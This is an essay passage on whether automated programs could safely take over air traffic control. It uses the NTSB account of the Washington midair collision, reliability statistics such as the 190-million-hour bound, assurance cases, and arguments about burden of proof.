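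Both sides of the argument about automation could use this accident. Supporters of automation can point to an overloaded controller, a supervisor who had worked for over four hours and missed the developing conflict, and pilots who said they could see the other aircraft before they hit it. Opponents can point out that TCAS gave no instruction when it mattered most, and that the tower's alert was easy to discount because it was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous half-hour. The NTSB also concluded that the tower should have had a separate helicopter controller, who might have given an earlier and better warning.

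NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins the official account of the cause with the FAA, which had put a helicopter route very close to a runway's approach path and had failed to review it regularly. A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude, over the river's eastern shore, would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach. The NTSB also blamed the air traffic system for relying too much on pilots to see and avoid each other. It then lists the tower's workload, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, and their flying above the permitted altitude. The final report, NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), makes 50 recommendations, which include better training as well as better equipment.

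The collision shows that all these safeguards can fail within two minutes, and that visual separation was not a sufficient safeguard on that route at night. But one accident doesn't show how often such failures happen. It also can't show that a program would have done better in the controller's place, because there was no such program.

Simulation can provide a little more evidence. The NTSB simulated this encounter with a newer collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xa, in the jet. With advisories allowed down to 300 feet, the simulated risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. However, the same setting might cause needless manoeuvres in thousands of ordinary landings. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate the safety of a lower limit before requiring airlines to adopt it.

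### Which sources deserve the most weight?

In a policy that Homendy quotes, the FAA prefers analysis to observation and observation to judgement, because it expects analysis to have the smallest margin of error. That order seems too simple for comparing people with machines, because an analysis can be precise and still rest on a model that leaves out whatever goes wrong.

The most direct way to compare people and programs is to give them the same traffic in a simulator. Experimenters can repeat a conflict with different winds and let simulated aircraft collide, but the results depend on the quality of the simulator. Keane and colleagues distinguish accuracy, meaning how closely a simulation matches recorded data, from fidelity, meaning how realistically and completely it represents the airspace. Bluebird's digital twin leaves out military and police aircraft unless they affect civil traffic.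 This exclusion is sensible above 19,500 feet, but in a simulation of Washington's airport it might have left out the helicopter routes.

Operational records come next, and they are better for some questions because they include surprises that no simulator's designer imagined. Their main weakness is that they cover only the arrangement people actually used. If managers run a program only on quiet nights, it will probably have fewer incidents per hour than daytime human controllers, however good it is. A fair comparison would match those nights with equally quiet nights under human controllers.

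Records also depend on who compiles them. Pilots reported about 18 close calls a year between helicopters and airplanes near the airport to one voluntary system in the years before the Washington collision. Aircraft position data show that helicopters and airplanes came within one nautical mile and 400 feet of each other about 390 times a month. These figures measure different things, and many of those encounters were probably under control. But an automatic system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none as a near mid-air collision. The NTSB asked for an objective definition of a close encounter, which any comparison of people with machines would also need.

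A shadow trial is most informative about the program's first clearance in each conflict, before the simulated aircraft and the real ones drift apart.

Controllers' testimony is hard to rank because its value depends on the question. After a near miss in 2013, a group of controllers at the Washington tower proposed moving or removing the stretch of helicopter route where the collision later happened. They recognised the hazard years before the FAA acted. But the tower's supervisor told investigators that a separate helicopter controller had not been needed in the last hour because they had only one helicopter at a time. The traffic data show five at one point. Testimony is therefore good evidence of where the dangers are and how people really work, but weak evidence of numbers. It is weaker still as evidence of whether a program the witness has never used could do the job.

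Controllers have an interest in keeping their jobs, just as a program's developers have an interest in selling it. These interests are a reason to look for measurements, though they don't make either group's claims false.

Outside experts can list things that might go wrong, and instructors can grade a trainee or an agent fairly consistently. They are less reliable at predicting what machines will be able to do. Simon and Newell greatly overestimated what computers would do in their own time, and Dreyfus greatly underestimated what they can do now.

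Analogies with other industries should count least. Reactor protection shows that people can leave an urgent safety decision to a machine for decades, but it provides no error rate for air traffic control. An analogy is stronger if the two systems have similar time limits, equally clear criteria and a safe option when the machine is unsure. Reactor protection and air traffic control differ on the last point, because a reactor can shut down while thirty aircraft in a sector have to keep flying.

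### The accidents that never happen

Accident reports are also biased, because they leave out most of the times when people prevented an accident. For example, a controller may notice that a pilot has misheard an altitude and correct the mistake. The flight then lands on time, so nobody investigates.

Homendy cites two studies that suggest how much this might hide. Allendoerfer and colleagues analysed 607 conflict alerts at American facilities in 2007. In 67% of the cases where controllers took action over a conflict, they did so before the alert. The other study, published by EUROCONTROL in 2011, found that 15% of threats, such as a blocked radio call, led to an error and that 13% of errors reduced the margin of safety. At those rates, a thousand threats would lead to 150 errors, about 20 of which would reduce the margin of safety, and very few of those would end in an accident.

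Many conflicts end without anyone intervening because an aircraft was going to turn anyway, so it would be wrong to credit people with every safe outcome. Accident reports also leave out cases where TCAS prevented a collision, or where a controller caused a problem that a colleague or pilot then corrected.

Researchers could replay ordinary shifts to estimate how many losses of separation controllers prevent that a program would not. For each intervention by a controller, they would simulate the traffic without it, and then again with a program in charge. If 30 out of 100 interventions prevented a loss of separation, and the program would have prevented 28 of those losses, the controller's special contribution would be the other two. Researchers would also have to look for losses of separation that the controller caused and the program would have avoided. These comparisons would be much better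 evidence for or against a human role than a collection of famous rescues.

### Why a clean record needs 190 million hours

Suppose that a program controls traffic for *n* flight hours without an accident. If its true rate is *r* accidents per flight hour, the chance of such a clean record is about e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

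e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

After a million accident-free hours, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is three per million hours. The true rate may be far lower, but establishing that requires evidence beyond this record.

For comparison, EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001) set the maximum tolerable probability of air traffic management directly contributing to an accident of a commercial aircraft at 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or about one accident in 65 million hours. European states and air traffic providers use this figure when they define their own targets, according to *Quantitative Safety Levels*.

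Dividing 3 by 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 190 million flight hours. Europe has roughly 11 million flights a year, averaging about an hour and a half each, so a program would have to control all of them for nearly 12 years without contributing to an accident. In a single sector averaging ten aircraft around the clock, the test would take about 2,200 years. If one accident happened during the test, the requirement would rise to about 310 million hours.

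Even this is too lenient, because the target covers the whole system of people, procedures and equipment. A program that did one job in that system could account for only part of the permitted risk. If that part were a tenth, the program would need 1.9 billion hours.

The calculation also assumes that neither the program nor the traffic changes. Strictly speaking, every software update starts the count again.

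### What testing and assurance can add

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the same problem for systems such as flight controls. With a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, running the software until it failed would take more than a million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at the same time.

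They also considered whether engineers could instead extrapolate from the rate at which they find and fix bugs. Going by the trend for one experimental program, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. The last bug would cause a failure so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli noted a theoretical exception for software that receives inputs slowly and that engineers can test much faster than real time, but they set it aside because most real-time software isn't like that. Air traffic control may come closer to this exception than flight controls, since a controller issues a few clearances a minute at most. A hundred copies of Bluebird's digital twin, each running 200 times faster than real time with ten aircraft in the sector, could simulate 190 million flight hours in about 40 days.

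A long record without failures in a simulator would be impressive, but it would only show that the program is safe in the simulator's world. If the simulator never blocks a radio call, the record can't show how the program handles one. More simulated hours lower the upper bound on the failure rate in the simulator without making the simulator more realistic.

Another way to reach very low failure rates is to have a second program check the first. If each program misses one conflict in 10,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one conflict in 100 million. But if even 1% of the first program's misses have a cause that makes the second miss the conflict too, such as an ambiguous waypoint code, both will miss about one in a million. Butler and Finelli argued that engineers cannot assume independence, and that experiments cannot establish it at such low failure rates. A controller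 who checks a program isn't independent of it either if its good record has made the controller less watchful.

Engineers therefore supplement tests with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is good enough for a particular use. As Keane and colleagues describe it, the developers state one main claim, break it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. They also write down their assumptions. An assurance case for a traffic program might include these claims:

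- The program never issues a clearance whose safety depends on a later radio call. Engineers might be able to prove this from the program's rules.
- It detects conflicts at least as early as controllers do. Trials on the same traffic could test this.
- If it stops, aircraft stay apart for fifteen minutes. Simulations could test this, on the assumption that pilots keep to their last clearance.

EUROCONTROL's 2001 requirement accepts such a mixture. It allows providers to combine statistical evidence with arguments from professional judgement and good working practices.

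An assurance case lets a critic challenge a particular assumption, such as the one about pilots, instead of having to trust or distrust the whole program. It doesn't make a thousand hours of testing equivalent to 190 million. The people who write it also usually want the system approved, and they may overlook a hazard.

Specialists disagree somewhat about how much reliability anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) was more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

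### Could controllers pass the same test?

No individual controller could meet the 190-million-hour standard. A controller who works 1,200 hours a year at the screen for 30 years, handling ten aircraft at a time on average, accumulates 360,000 flight hours, so meeting the standard would take more than 500 such careers without an accident. Managers license controllers after exams and supervised practice, and otherwise rely on common knowledge about people.

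Air traffic controllers as a group have worked hundreds of millions of hours with very few accidents, which is good evidence that the present system is safe. But that system also includes TCAS, conflict alerts and flow management, so the record doesn't show how much of the safety comes from having humans choose the clearances. Much of the record also dates from years when traffic and equipment were different.

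It is even harder to show that people are safer than a program, or the reverse. Suppose one has exactly the European target accident rate and the other has half that rate. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 75 accidents in total, and more than three billion flight hours on each side, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Nobody would allow it to continue that long. The accident record therefore can't establish that humans are safer than machines at a controller's job, or that a new program is safer than humans.

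Less serious events, such as losses of separation, are common enough to compare. If controllers lost separation once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented rate), about five million hours each for controllers and the program would be enough to detect a twofold difference. But losses of separation may not predict collisions equally well for people and programs. A program might often let aircraft pass 4.9 miles apart when the minimum is five, which is almost harmless, and once in ten years put two on a collision course.

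It is reasonable to demand more evidence from a program than from a newly licensed controller, because a fault in the program may affect every sector running it at once, while a controller's bad habit affects one position at a time. But evidence from all copies of a program can also be combined. A thousand sectors running the same version for a year provide a thousand years of evidence about it, whereas a thousand controllers working for a year provide only one year of evidence about each controller.

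### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends largely on who has to produce more of it, and safety rules generally put that burden on whoever wants a change. EUROCONTROL, for example, requires a provider to identify the hazards and assess the risks of any change to the people, procedures or equipment in its system. A manager has to justify replacing a controller's decision with a program's, but usually doesn't have to justify keeping the current arrangement.

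There is a good argument for caution about replacing the present system, which has a long record that a new one would lack. If the new system performs worse than expected and controllers have already lost their skills, it may be impossible to go back.

The Washington collision shows the danger of keeping an existing arrangement without requiring anyone to show that it is safe. The FAA required annual reviews of helicopter routes, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had done them in Washington. Controllers who wanted to move the route met resistance and, in effect, had to prove that it was dangerous.

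Delay can also lead to deaths. The NTSB had recommended for years that more aircraft carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. In November 2024 the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate. The collision happened two months later, and according to the NTSB's simulation, ADS-B In could have given the jet's crew a first warning 59 seconds before it. The equipment would have informed the pilots and left the decision to them, so the danger of delay is a reason to adopt tools that inform people as well as machines that decide.

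Collision-avoidance systems that do choose a manoeuvre are an older example. The FAA and the airlines rejected the devices of the early 1970s, and TCAS was not required on all American airliners until 1993. In between, airliners collided with light aircraft over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, killing 226 people. It is uncertain whether the early devices would have saved them. The light aircraft at Cerritos wasn't transmitting its altitude, and crews used to needless alarms might have ignored a valid one.

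A simple calculation suggests when caution is worthwhile. In an invented example, a large network has one accident a year. Experts think a new program has a 90% chance of halving that rate and a 10% chance of tripling it. Five years of either testing or use would be enough to find out which.

| Policy | Expected accidents in 20 years |
|---|---|
| Never introduce the program | 20 |
| Introduce it now, with no way back | 15 |
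| Test it for five years, then use it only if it is better | 13.25 |
| Introduce it now, and withdraw it after five years if it is worse | 12 |

Refusing the program permanently is the worst policy here. Testing it first is better if the network couldn't withdraw it later, or if the chance of tripling the rate is above 20%. Otherwise, waiting would do more expected harm than adopting the program untested.

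The maxims Moor rejected could be useful as presumptions instead of rules. For example, the presumption that people should be able to override a program would stand until someone showed that overriding it does more harm than good. Moor thought that people have a continuing responsibility to ask why a computer should make a decision rather than a human. He also recognised that humans can mistakenly keep making decisions they should have handed over.

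The more a change puts at risk and the harder it is to undo, the more evidence it should require. A provider that wants to try a program on four aircraft at three in the morning, with a controller in the room who still handles traffic every day, should need much less evidence than one that wants to close its training college.
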